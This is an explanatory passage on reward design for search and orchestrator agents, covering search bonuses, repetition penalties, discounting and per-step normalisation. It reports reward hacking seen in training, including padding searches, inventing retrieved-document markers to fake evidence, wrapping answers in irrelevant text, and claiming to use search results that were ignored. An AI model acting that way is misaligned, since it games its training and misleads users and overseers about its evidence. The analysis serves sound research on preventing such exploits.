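Moonshot AI used a bonus to train a model to divide up its work. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on a later model than Kimi-Researcher, describes an orchestrator, a model that can either do a task itself or create subagents to work on parts of it at the same time. The company says on its product site, Kimi, that the system can run up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Training updates only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents fixed, because a correct final answer doesn't show that each subagent did its part well.

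Left to itself, the orchestrator tends to do everything alone, which Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. This resembles the problem with the Llama model that never searched. The company's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, and the last term scores the result of the whole task. Moonshot AI added the middle term because an orchestrator can collect the first reward by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work. During training, the company lowers both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the task result counts at the end.

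The bonus was not the only pressure to delegate. Moonshot AI wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls, such as gathering facts from many independent sources. It also measured the length of a rollout in critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (steps by the orchestrator in stage t + steps by its slowest subagent in stage t)

If the orchestrator uses one step to create three subagents that take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage takes 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps. One agent would need 20 steps for the same work. Adding a fourth subagent with a pointless task of 8 steps would leave the count at 11. Counting critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to split up long jobs but does not limit the total number of searches.

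Training accuracy and the degree of parallel work rose together. On tasks that require collecting many separate facts, the system with subagents had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison doesn't show whether Moonshot AI needed the bonus to train the orchestrator, since the tasks and the limit on critical steps might have been enough.

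*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes such bonuses as temporary scaffolds. They help until the orchestrator learns to create subagents, but if they stayed in place after that, it could earn reward by creating too many. The paper also notes that Moonshot AI has not published enough detail, including tests that remove one component at a time, for others to reproduce the method, so the paper's explanation of the bonus is a plausible interpretation of the design rather than an experimental finding.

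### What earns the bonus and when it stops

| System | What earns the bonus | Must the answer be right? | When the bonus stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | At least one search | No | After 350 questions |
| DeepDiver | Searching on a question that no rollout answered from memory | Yes | No fixed end, but a question earns no bonus when a rollout answers it from memory |
| ReZero | Each search after the first | No, but it must be complete | No end reported |
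| Kimi K2.5 | Creating subagents and completing subtasks | No | Both weights fall to zero during training |

A model that has just started to search will usually answer wrongly, so it seldom earns, and learns little from, a bonus that requires a right answer. Song and colleagues' bonus doesn't require one, so the model can earn it, but the bonus also reinforces wrong rollouts such as D. This does little harm over 350 questions, especially since the bonus is flat and a second search adds nothing to it. The retry reward has neither limit, because it grows with every call and Dao and Le report no point at which it ends.

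Giving a search bonus only for correct answers avoids rewarding failed rollouts, but it can also make the bonus redundant, as in DeepDiver, where the accuracy reward already favors the same rollouts. A team that first trains its model by imitation, or starts with one that already calls tools reliably, may not need a bonus to get the model searching. A bonus is most justified when a model can search but rarely does.

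An agent could keep searching unnecessarily after the bonus ends, because an outcome reward does not discourage harmless extra searches. With a flat bonus, that habit is at most one search per question. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI shows parallel work increasing gradually during training but gives no schedule for lowering the reward weights. The published curve therefore cannot show whether the orchestrator kept delegating because it helped with the task or because delegating had once earned a bonus.

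## How do agents exploit a reward for searching?

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus 0.1 for every search. In the example group, rollout B found the answer in two searches and now scores 1.2, while rollout C took six and scores 1.6. Rollout D scores 0.3 for three searches and a wrong answer, and A still scores 0. As with ReZero's retry reward, the update favors the longer search.

A wrong rollout can also outscore a right one. With 13 searches it earns 1.3, more than B's 1.2. If each search pays b, a wrong rollout with n searches beats a right one with m searches whenever

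n − m > 1/b

Halving the bonus to 0.05 raises this threshold from 10 extra searches to 20. A tight turn limit can prevent the problem. Search-R1's budget allows three searches, which at 0.1 each would add at most 0.3 to the reward. Kimi-Researcher can continue for more than 50 rounds, so a per-search bonus could easily outweigh its answer reward.

A smaller bonus doesn't help when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. The rewards then differ only in the bonus, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which gives the bonus full weight whatever its size.

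Long rollouts also often fail. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attempts per question from a 32-billion-parameter search agent on 266 BrowseComp questions. A single attempt was right 12.0% of the time. Choosing the answer with the fewest tool calls raised accuracy to 24.8%, compared with 18.8% for choosing the most common answer. Lu and colleagues think the agent stops early when it is confident of a good answer and keeps going when unsure. If so, an unlimited bonus for searching would give the largest rewards to the attempts least likely to be right.

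### Which limits remove the incentive?

The table shows how the usual safeguards change the scores. Rollout E is a new one that searches 13 times and answers wrongly.

| Bonus | A (0, wrong) | B (2, right) | C (6, right) | D (3, wrong) | E (13, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per search | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 for searching at all | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per search, at most 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
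| 0.1 per search, right answers only | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| None, after a warm-up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A flat bonus gives B and C the same reward, and so does withdrawing the bonus. Capping the bonus at 0.3 keeps wrong rollouts below right ones but still gives C slightly more than B, because B hasn't reached the cap. Giving the bonus only for right answers also keeps wrong rollouts at the bottom, but it leaves C's full lead over B in place. In their first training stage, Song and colleagues used a flat bonus and withdrew it early, which leaves agents little to gain by adding searches.

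A bonus that shrinks with each retry acts as a gradual cap on the total reward for retrying. Lin and colleagues write ReZero's retry reward as 1 + γ + γ² + …, where each retry earns a fixed fraction γ of what the previous one earned, so the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). If the first retry earned 0.1 and each later one earned half as much as the last, all the retries together would earn less than 0.2.

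Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, combine a cap with payment only for answers that earn some credit. A language model grades each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward R_acc is 0.9 times the grade. The bonus for N tool calls is

R_effort = min(0.005 · N, 0.15) · R_acc

The bonus reaches its maximum, 15% of the answer reward, after 30 calls. Extra calls can't make up for a worse grade, since a rollout graded 0.75 earns at most 0.78 with the full bonus, compared with 0.9 for a fully right answer with no calls. But between two right answers, C still scores higher than B, 0.927 to 0.909. When every rollout in a group is right, the group comparison depends entirely on small gaps like this one. Nong and colleagues also subtract 0.05 for each detected repetition of content, up to 0.5, so one repetition cancels the bonus for about 11 calls.

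They chose this design because they expected an unconditional bonus to encourage redundant calls. Their trained 9-billion-parameter agent outperformed its starting model on all three test sets, including XBench, a set of hard search questions, where its score rose from 51.1% to 59.8%. The recipe also included a long context and a rule that kept only the five latest tool results in full, so these gains don't show what the bonus contributed.

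### Exploits that appeared in training

*OpenReward (2025)* provides evidence that it matters whether a search reward requires a right answer. It trains a judge model that uses tools to gather evidence before grading long-form work, and it rewards tool use only when the final judgment is correct. In its ablations, removing that condition led to over-searching, while rewarding only the final judgment led to "lazy searching". The over-searching is close to the padding that the arithmetic predicts, though the model was grading answers rather than researching its own.

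Song and colleagues found a different exploit, which R1-Searcher's format rule forbids. The model made up documents by writing the markers for retrieved text itself and putting its own words between them, so its answer could appear to rest on evidence that no search had returned.

Song and colleagues don't say how often the agent invented documents or in which stage, so this may not have been a way to collect the search bonus. The bonus depended on the number of retrievals, so invented documents earned nothing if the software counted only real queries. The loss mask may have made the behavior harder to unlearn. If it identified documents by their markers alone, it also excluded the invented passages from the update.

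Agents can also exploit rewards for answers. When Song and colleagues rewarded any response that contained the reference answer, the model often wrote long responses with irrelevant material around it.

Another exploit appears in *SAGE (2025)*, which trains a model to rewrite search queries so that they return better results. Modern search software already does well with the original wording, so the model quickly learned to copy the query unchanged and still score highly. *SAGE* added a penalty and a prompt that encourages new wordings. The reward in that study depended on the quality of the results, not on the number of searches. If each search earned a bonus, the model would have at least as much incentive to copy, since a copied query would earn the same bonus as a new one.

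### A chemistry agent that kept calling tools

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for an agent that called its tools too often. The agent answered chemistry questions by calling programs such as molecular-weight calculators and compound databases, not by searching the web. Each question comes with a reference list of the calls it needs, 3.15 on average.

One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. It didn't penalize extra calls or reward the final answer. After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made almost all the necessary calls but averaged 18.33 calls per question. In 97% of attempts, it reached its call limit without answering. Dariani and colleagues give that limit as 16 calls, which is below the reported average, so the average may be unreliable.

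Of the calls, 49.6% counted as duplicates, meaning the agent had already used the same tool on that question. The arguments may have differed, so some of these calls could have been legitimate. But agents trained with better rewards reused a tool in only 0.6% to 3.9% of their calls, which suggests most of the repeats were unnecessary.

The better rewards used F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were on the reference list. Suppose a question needs three calls. An agent that makes exactly those three has a recall and an F1 of 1. An agent that makes 18 calls, including the right three, also has a recall of 1, but its F1 is 2 · 3 / (18 + 3), or about 0.29.

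With three versions of the F1 reward, the agents averaged 3.06 to 3.16 calls and always answered. Two of those versions did not reward the answer, but the agents still had a reason to stop once extra calls would lower the score. Dariani and colleagues skipped their usual imitation stage in this comparison to make each reward's faults easier to see. A model that had first learned from good examples might have been slower to exploit those faults.

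The recall reward counted each necessary call only once, so it was stricter than a bonus for every search. The lack of a penalty for extra calls was enough to cause the failure. The precision remedy is harder to apply to web search, because designers can rarely list in advance the searches a question needs.

### Searches whose results go unused

An agent can also search and then ignore what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. Under its definition, the agent earns a high reward by following the format and answering correctly, but its reasoning and actions don't depend on what the tools return. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool but guesses the answer from memory.

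A search bonus would encourage tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes calls without using the results, because it would reward every search. Ma and colleagues didn't test this prediction. The agents they examined were rewarded only for the format and the answer, so tool-call hacking can occur without a search bonus.

Ma and colleagues' main evidence comes from DeepResearcher, an earlier web-search agent that they retrained with a larger set of tools. Web searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and opening web pages only 3.2%. They take this as a sign that it failed to learn what the different tools are for. But search results include short extracts from pages, which the agent may still have been reading, so the tool counts alone don't show that it ignored its evidence.

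In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". In the one example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The agent trained with their own method marked the result as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool. They report seeing this contrast consistently but give no rate.

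Their remedy requires the agent to account for each result. Every retrieved item gets an identifier, and after each tool call the agent must declare whether the results helped and cite the items it relied on. The reward for a rollout in the correct format is

R = (R_cite + R_pt + R_a) / 3

R_cite scores each declaration +1 if it is well formed, consistent and cites real identifiers, and −1 otherwise, then averages the scores over the rollout. R_pt tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. If the agent said "yes", the software swaps the cited text for unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent said "no", the software inserts a plausible passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "yes". The main experiments test one step per rollout.

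R_a scores the answer. Early in training, the score depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct.

R_cite works something like a flat bonus for searching. A rollout without a tool call gets 0, while one search followed by a valid declaration gets 1, even if the declaration is that the search was useless. That is as much as a right answer contributes late in training. But more searches don't raise the average, so padding isn't rewarded.

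Over seven question sets, the new agent averaged 67.4% accuracy as scored by an automatic judge, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the larger tool set. The rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the new agent was first trained to imitate examples from GPT-5 and DeepResearcher's training has no such stage. Imitation alone reached only 41.9%. Removing the reward for supported answers made training unstable and often caused it to collapse.

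The checks still allow searches that don't affect the answer. R_pt tests whether the declaration responds to the evidence, which is easier to measure than whether the answer does. An agent could answer from memory, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. That would be acceptable for many purposes, since the reader gets a right answer with a valid source, but the search would have contributed only the citation.

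### Penalties for repeated searches

Instead of paying for searches, a designer can charge for the ones that repeat earlier work. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, had noticed during training that agents made repetitive confirmatory queries, which wasted their budget and made hallucinations worse. They score each round of searching as information gain minus a redundancy penalty:

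Gₜ = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

Pₜ = (number of documents already seen) / (number of documents returned)

The question set supplies n reference documents that contain the necessary facts. For reference document i, cᵢ is its similarity to the closest document from this round, and mᵢ is its highest similarity to any document from earlier rounds. A search that returns two old documents and one new one gets a penalty of 2/3. A search that returns nothing new gets a gain of 0 and a penalty of 1, which is as large as the reward for a perfect answer.

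The total information gain over a rollout is at most 1, however many searches the agent runs, because each reference document adds to it only when a search improves on that document's best match so far. An agent can still over-search for small gains, because there is no penalty for a search that returns new but irrelevant documents.

Wang and colleagues trained versions with and without each part. The table gives the average exact match over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The 7-billion-parameter runs, but not the 3-billion-parameter runs, also included a reward for queries that matched reference keywords.

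| Reward for each round | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Redundancy penalty only | 19.0% | 34.0% |
| Information gain only | 29.8% | 31.5% |
| Both | 30.0% | 36.2% |

For the smaller model, nearly all of the improvement came from rewarding information gain, and adding the penalty made almost no difference. For the larger model, accuracy was slightly lower with the information gain reward alone than with neither that reward nor the penalty, but adding the penalty raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The larger model may have repeated searches for small gains until the penalty discouraged it, but these scores measure accuracy, not repeated searches. The difference between the models could also be due to chance or the keyword reward.

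Lu and colleagues penalize similar wording instead of repeated documents. For each pair of queries in a rollout, they divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both. "Britney Spears birthplace" and "Britney Spears hometown" share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. The reward is

r′ = r − 0.1 · S

where r is 1 for a right answer in the correct format and 0 otherwise, and S is the average similarity over all pairs. The penalty applies to right and wrong rollouts alike. It never exceeds 0.1, so a right rollout always beats a wrong one.

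In an ablation on 266 BrowseComp questions, the penalty reduced tool calls by about 14%, and accuracy late in training was about 20% higher. If that 20% is relative, the gain is roughly two percentage points, or about five questions. The result is better evidence that the penalty saves calls without hurting accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

Because the penalty depends on the average similarity between queries, an agent could in theory reduce it by adding a pointless search. Two identical queries have a similarity of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.1. Adding a third query that shares no words with them lowers the average to 1/3 and the penalty to 0.033. Lu and colleagues don't report this behavior.

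### When rephrasing is worthwhile

Both penalties can punish an agent for sensible persistence. Nong and colleagues explain that a good query may miss the evidence because the relevant page uses an alias, a different spelling or other keywords. The agent then has to reword the query, which ReZero's retry bonus was meant to encourage. The two penalties treat these retries differently.

| Second search | Penalty on similar wording (*DeepDive*) | Penalty on repeated documents (*StepSearch*) |
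|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words, new documents | Yes | No |
| Different words, same documents | No | Yes |
| Nearly the same words, same documents | Yes | Yes |

Checking the documents a search returns is fairer than checking the words of its query when a small change of wording succeeds. But it fully penalizes a reasonable attempt that happens to return the same pages. Checking the words spares that attempt if its phrasing is truly different, but it penalizes successful corrections and misses repeated searches that use synonyms.

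Lu and colleagues' penalty is small, which gives some protection against discouraging useful rephrasing. An agent that rephrases repeatedly and finds the answer still earns at least 0.9, while one that gives up and answers wrongly earns 0 or less. This protection disappears when every rollout on a question fails, because the penalty is then the only difference between their rewards and the group comparison gives it full weight. Training could therefore discourage rephrasing on very hard questions, where it might be needed. Groups in which every rollout failed may have been common, because Lu and colleagues trained on questions that GPT-4o with basic search had failed in all four attempts.

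Even with the repetition penalty, Lu and colleagues' agent averaged more tool calls on the BrowseComp subset after reinforcement learning (36.3) than before (32.7). They acknowledge that it over-searches and attribute this to training mainly on difficult questions. A penalty on repetition can't prevent over-searching if the extra searches are all different.

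## What does discounting long rollouts do?

A discount can discourage extra searches even when they are all different, because it depends on how many steps a rollout takes and not on what the steps contain. Under Moonshot AI's discount for Kimi-Researcher, step i of a right rollout with T steps receives the reward

rᵢ = r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is the discount factor. The last step gets the full reward, and every earlier step gets γ times as much as the step after it.

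Suppose γ is 0.9. In the example group, rollout B has three steps and rollout C has seven, counting the answer as a step.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 (answer) | | | | |
| C | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 (answer) |

A and D are wrong, so none of their steps earns anything.

B's answer earns no more than C's, but at step 3, B earns 1 for answering while C earns 0.66 for searching again. If both have found the same evidence by then, the discount favors answering.

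The discount is a poor guide to which of C's searches were useful. The first two may have found everything C needed, yet they get less credit than the four pointless searches that followed. Training can discourage those four only because B answered correctly without them. If every correct rollout on a question includes the same four pointless searches, the update has no shorter correct rollout to favor.

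A strong discount can also discourage good early searches. Suppose a question needs 20 searches, every rollout makes 20, and half of them succeed. With γ = 0.9, the first search in a successful rollout earns only 0.12, while the average over all steps in the group is about 0.21. If the baseline is that average, the update makes the first search less likely even in the rollouts that succeeded. With γ = 0.995, the first search earns 0.90 and the average is 0.48, so the update makes that search more likely.

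### When another search pays

The discount implies a stopping rule. Suppose the agent would be right with probability p if it answered now, and with probability q if it searched once more and then answered. Answering now earns p on average. Searching first puts one more step between the decision and the end of the rollout, so it earns γq. The search pays only if

q > p/γ

Since q cannot exceed 1, no search is worthwhile once p is greater than γ. An agent trained with γ = 0.95 gains nothing from checking an answer that is 96% likely to be right.

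For k more searches, the threshold becomes p/γᵏ. The table shows how high the chance of a right answer must rise if the agent starts at p = 0.5.

| γ | After 1 more search | After 10 more searches | Most searches that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.556 | impossible | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.526 | 0.835 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.553 | 68 |
| 0.995 | 0.503 | 0.526 | 138 |

With γ = 0.95, ten more searches must raise the chance of success from 0.5 to about 0.84. With γ = 0.995, an increase of less than three percentage points is enough.

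With a discount of γ per search, another search is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's chance of being right from p to at least p/γ, so the required gain is small on hard questions, where p is low. With γ = 0.95, an agent with a 4% chance of being right must expect another search to raise it to about 4.2%, while an agent at 90% must expect to reach about 94.7%. A fixed penalty per search would require the same gain in percentage points in both cases.

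A failure earns nothing, whether it comes after three searches or thirty. An agent that can't yet answer correctly has no reason to give up, because continuing might lead to a success, which earns more than zero. The discount therefore shortens successful rollouts but puts no direct pressure on long failures, which can account for much of the cost of searching.

The stopping rule describes what the reward favors, but an agent can follow it only as well as it can judge how likely its answer is to be right. An agent that has found a convincing but wrong answer will stop too early. A discount strengthens the incentive to do so, because the search that would expose the error lowers the reward whenever the answer is right.

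### Why the discount leaves failures alone

Some training recipes give wrong answers a negative reward. Discounting that reward as well would penalize a long failure less than a short one. With a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, the first step of D, which fails after three searches, would receive −0.73, while the first step of a rollout that fails after 13 searches would receive −0.25.

The agent could even gain from a search that it knows to be useless. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, answering now is worth

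p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average. A useless search leaves p unchanged and multiplies this value by γ. When p is below 0.5, the value is negative, so multiplying it by γ brings it closer to zero. An agent that expects to be wrong would do best to keep searching until it hits the turn limit.

Moonshot AI's rule avoids this problem by discounting only correct rollouts. A baseline doesn't bring the problem back if the designer subtracts it after applying the discount, because each step of a failed rollout then has a reward of zero minus the baseline, no matter how long the rollout was.

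### How strong was Kimi-Researcher's discount?

Moonshot AI says only that γ lies between 0 and 1. The ablation it describes tests the agent's memory system. A model trained with that system used 30% more iterations and performed better. The announcement includes no similar comparison for the discount. The company's Kimi site lists this announcement as the technical report for its Deep Research feature.

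We can't infer the discount factor γ from Kimi-Researcher's average of 23 steps per task either. In a correct rollout of that length, the first step would earn about 0.10 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 with γ = 0.995. On the training tasks that require tools, p is close to zero at the start, so a long rollout would be worthwhile even with a strong discount.

The agent's 200 or more web addresses per task come to about nine per step. Because the discount depends on steps and the search tool accepts parallel queries, an agent can respond by putting more queries into each step. That would save the user time but would not necessarily reduce search fees or the amount of text the model has to read.

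### A discount of half a percent per round

In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without a discount. They used the same formula as Moonshot AI, with γ = 0.995. They wanted the agent to prefer five well-chosen steps to twenty meandering ones, since every interaction takes time and money.

The agent works in rounds. In each round, it thinks, updates a running report of its findings, and either uses a tool or answers. The next round starts with only the question, the report, and the last action and its result. The context therefore stays about the same size however long the agent works.

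Chen and colleagues first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate example rollouts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 4,096 questions, with 16 rollouts per question and at most 32 rounds per rollout. The table gives the results over six question sets.

| Training | Average turns | Average accuracy | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.45 | 45.5% | 34.9% |
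| Reinforcement learning, no discount | 19.13 | 48.3% | 38.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, γ = 0.995 | 18.04 | 49.1% | 37.3% |

The discount reduced the number of turns by 5.7%, but the agent still took more turns than it had before reinforcement learning. That stage added 2.68 turns without the discount and 1.59 with it, so the discount removed about two-fifths of the increase.

Under the stopping rule, discounting should have a small effect. With γ = 0.995, a search is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by just over half a percent of its current value. Chen and colleagues call the training signal from discounting strong, noting that the third step receives a reward of 0.99 in a 5-step rollout and 0.918 in a 20-step one. But an agent usually chooses between searching once more and stopping, and discounting changes the reward for that choice by half a percent.

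The 0.8-point gain in average accuracy is weak evidence that the discount makes agents more accurate. Most of it comes from XBench, where accuracy was 71.0% with the discount and 67.0% without it. XBench has fewer than 200 questions, according to Moonshot AI, so a four-point difference is fewer than eight answers. Without XBench, the average gain over the other five test sets is about 0.2 points. The agent with the discount scored one point lower on BrowseComp, which demands the most searching, and 0.4 points lower on a Chinese version of it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they are in the direction one would expect if the discount cut some necessary searches.

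The discounted agent still took many turns on hard questions when the limit allowed it. On 200 BrowseComp questions with a limit of 2,048 turns, it used 80.1 turns on average, compared with a maximum of 32 in training.

Chen and colleagues also cite the training curve as evidence of efficiency. The training reward rose by 30.9%, more than accuracy rose on either version of BrowseComp, and they conclude that the agent learned to solve more tasks and to solve them in fewer steps. The discount is too weak to support this conclusion. Shortening a correct rollout from 32 rounds to one would raise its average reward per round by only about 8%, so most of the rise must come from more correct answers on the training questions, which differ from the test questions anyway. The turn counts in the table are better evidence.

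The comparison between the two agents has few other confounds. The full method also drops some training samples, typically less than 1%, so that the rest divide evenly among the processors. Chen and colleagues did not try other values of γ, so the study does not show how strong the discount could be before accuracy fell.

### How a mild discount can become a strong one

Even a γ close to 1 can strongly discourage long rollouts, because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small discount just as it magnifies a small search bonus. Chen and colleagues make the group comparison over every round of every rollout on a question. The table shows this comparison for the first searches of B and C, with and without the wrong rollouts A and D in the group.

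| Group | γ | Advantage of B's first search | Advantage of C's first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.995 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| B and C only | 0.995 | +0.20 | −1.83 |
| B and C only | 0.9 | +0.11 | −1.68 |

In the full group, nearly all of the standard deviation comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, so C's longer route lowers its advantage only slightly. When both rollouts are right, their returns differ only because of the discount, and C's first search gets a strongly negative advantage. Changing γ from 0.995 to 0.9 makes the discount per step about twenty times as large but barely changes these advantages.

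*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) works out the same effect for a length penalty on models that reason without searching. Suppose every answer in a group is right and the penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The mean is then 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer, which has a reward of 1, gets the advantage

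(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

whatever α is. In an ablation, dividing by the standard deviation made responses shorten rapidly, and accuracy dropped sharply along with their length.

The simplest remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by a fixed factor of 6, so rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 have less effect on training than rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In a diagnostic test, the model improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without the division. Neither study trained search agents, but the arithmetic applies to any reward with small differences. Moonshot AI's main algorithm, REINFORCE, does not divide by the standard deviation in its basic form, so a mild discount can have only a mild effect there.

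Chen and colleagues kept the division, but they got some protection from using only questions that the imitation-trained model answered correctly one to three times in five attempts. At a success rate of 60%, all 16 rollouts would be right in only about one in 3,500 groups. Such groups become more common as the agent improves, so the pressure to be brief can grow during training even though γ stays the same.

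### Comparing steps from the same starting point

A discount works best when training compares decisions that the agent made in the same situation. The GiGPO algorithm does this by finding steps in different rollouts that the agent took from nearly the same state, judged by text similarity. It compares the discounted rewards of those steps and adds the result to the ordinary group-relative advantage.

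If B and C had found the same evidence after two searches, GiGPO could compare their third steps, where B answers and earns 1 while C searches again and earns 0.66. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives B's answer +1 and C's search −1. Any γ below 1 would also give +1 and −1. GiGPO therefore strongly discourages a search that only delays a right answer, although a separate weight controls how much this comparison counts in the update.

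Zhao and colleagues compared GiGPO with Search-R1's outcome-only method, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, using the same model, training questions and code for all four. IGPO rewards each search for how much it raises the log probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Tree-GRPO returns to intermediate points in finished rollouts, samples new continuations from them and compares the branches.

The table adds the other three methods to the earlier comparison of Search-R1 with the untrained model on 2,000 questions. Recall is the share of supporting documents that the searches retrieved. The figures in parentheses are for the untrained model.

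| Method | Search turns | Exact match | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 63.5% | 49.6% (40.0%) | 10.5% (7.6%) |
| Search-R1 | 2.00 | 64.0% | 37.2% (41.7%) | 4.2% (7.9%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 59.5% | 39.8% (42.6%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 66.1% | 43.1% (43.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) |

The model trained with GiGPO searched the least, and it was the only one that wrote better queries than before training. It was almost as accurate as Search-R1 and took fewer turns. Its better recall may have made further searches unnecessary, or the pressure to finish quickly may have forced it to write more effective queries. It may also have learned to send more queries per call, which the Hermes format allows.

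IGPO searched the most and had the highest overlap, but it was also the most accurate on these questions. The overlap does not clearly show that training made its searches more repetitive, because 36.0% of the untrained model's results were also repeats when it continued from IGPO's search histories. By the third search on a two-hop question, there is often little left to find. Training more clearly made Tree-GRPO's searches more repetitive, since its overlap was three times that of the untrained model.

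Zhao and colleagues attribute GiGPO's short rollouts to its discount. They think IGPO searches more because its reward for information gain dominates the update when the final answer is wrong. This is plausible, but no run in the study changes only the discount. GiGPO also differs from Search-R1 in matching steps by state, and IGPO discounts its rewards as well. The study doesn't report the discount factor γ for either method.

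GiGPO's search count was also low in other settings. Averaged over the study's five combinations of model and tool format, GiGPO used 1.62 search turns, 19% fewer than Search-R1's 2.01, and both averaged 44.4% exact match. In the three combinations that used the one-query tag format, GiGPO must have sent fewer queries as well.

GiGPO still searched little when the team raised the limit from 4 turns to 32 in both training and testing. It averaged 1.41 turns, while Search-R1 averaged 5.40. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives higher ones.) Searching little is an advantage on questions that mostly need two searches, but an agent that learned to stop after one or two might do badly on questions that need twenty.

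The result for IGPO is much less stable. With the same model and tool format but larger batch sizes, the IGPO-trained agent averaged about 1.5 turns instead of 3. With the Search-R1 tags, the same model averaged 1.92 turns, fewer than the agent trained with the Search-R1 method. Rewarding information gain at each step therefore does not reliably make an agent search more.

### Giving long and short rollouts equal weight

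In *SFR-DeepResearch*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025) regulated the number of tool calls without discounting the reward. Their agents could search the web, read pages and run code. The training questions were hard enough that an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini needed up to 50 tool calls for a single question, so rollouts varied widely in length.

If every step in a rollout has the same advantage and training adds up the steps, long rollouts have more influence than short ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide the advantage by the number of steps T:

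Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) · Tᵢ)

The table shows the effect on the example group, again counting the answer as a step.

| Rollout | Steps | Answer | Advantage per step, undivided | Advantage per step, divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | wrong | −1 | −1 |
| B | 3 | right | +1 | +0.33 |
| C | 7 | right | +1 | +0.14 |
| D | 4 | wrong | −1 | −0.25 |

In this group, the division makes the update favor searching less strongly. By a rough tally, the advantages of the group's search steps add up to +5 without the division, mostly because C has six of them, while those of the answer steps add up to zero. With the division, the search steps total +0.77 and the answer steps −0.77, so the gap between the two totals shrinks from 5 to about 1.5. The update still favors searching, as it should when the only rollout without a search is wrong.

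Nguyen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with and without the division. Without it, the number of tool calls rose rapidly, while the training reward and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, both fell. The agent had degenerated into repeating the same call. With the division, tool use grew more slowly and performance improved. The failure without the division is clear, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the results are training curves for a single agent size.

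Their explanation is that long rollouts dominate the update and therefore become more common, even when they fail. This accounts for long rollouts that succeed, since each one reinforces many decisions to search again, but it does not fully account for those that fail. A negative advantage should make their steps less likely, and more steps should add to that effect. A study that Zhao and colleagues discuss may explain the failures. It found that right and wrong rollouts often contain very similar tool calls, so punishing the wrong ones also suppresses correct behavior and can make training collapse. If so, a long failure could do a lot of damage, and dividing by its length would limit that damage.

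The division makes each step of a long failure count for less, whereas Moonshot AI's discount doesn't affect failures. In principle, the division could encourage the agent to fail slowly, as discounting a negative reward could, but Nguyen and colleagues saw the opposite in training. They also report that long failures became more common in runs without the division, even when they penalized length directly.

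## Can a charge per search save calls without making the agent stop too early?

A discount makes a slow success worth less than a quick one, but a designer can also penalize each search directly. The penalty might reflect what the search tool costs or how long users are willing to wait. It risks premature stopping, in which the agent answers before finding the evidence the question needs. This risk depends largely on which rollouts receive the penalty.

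### Which rollouts pay

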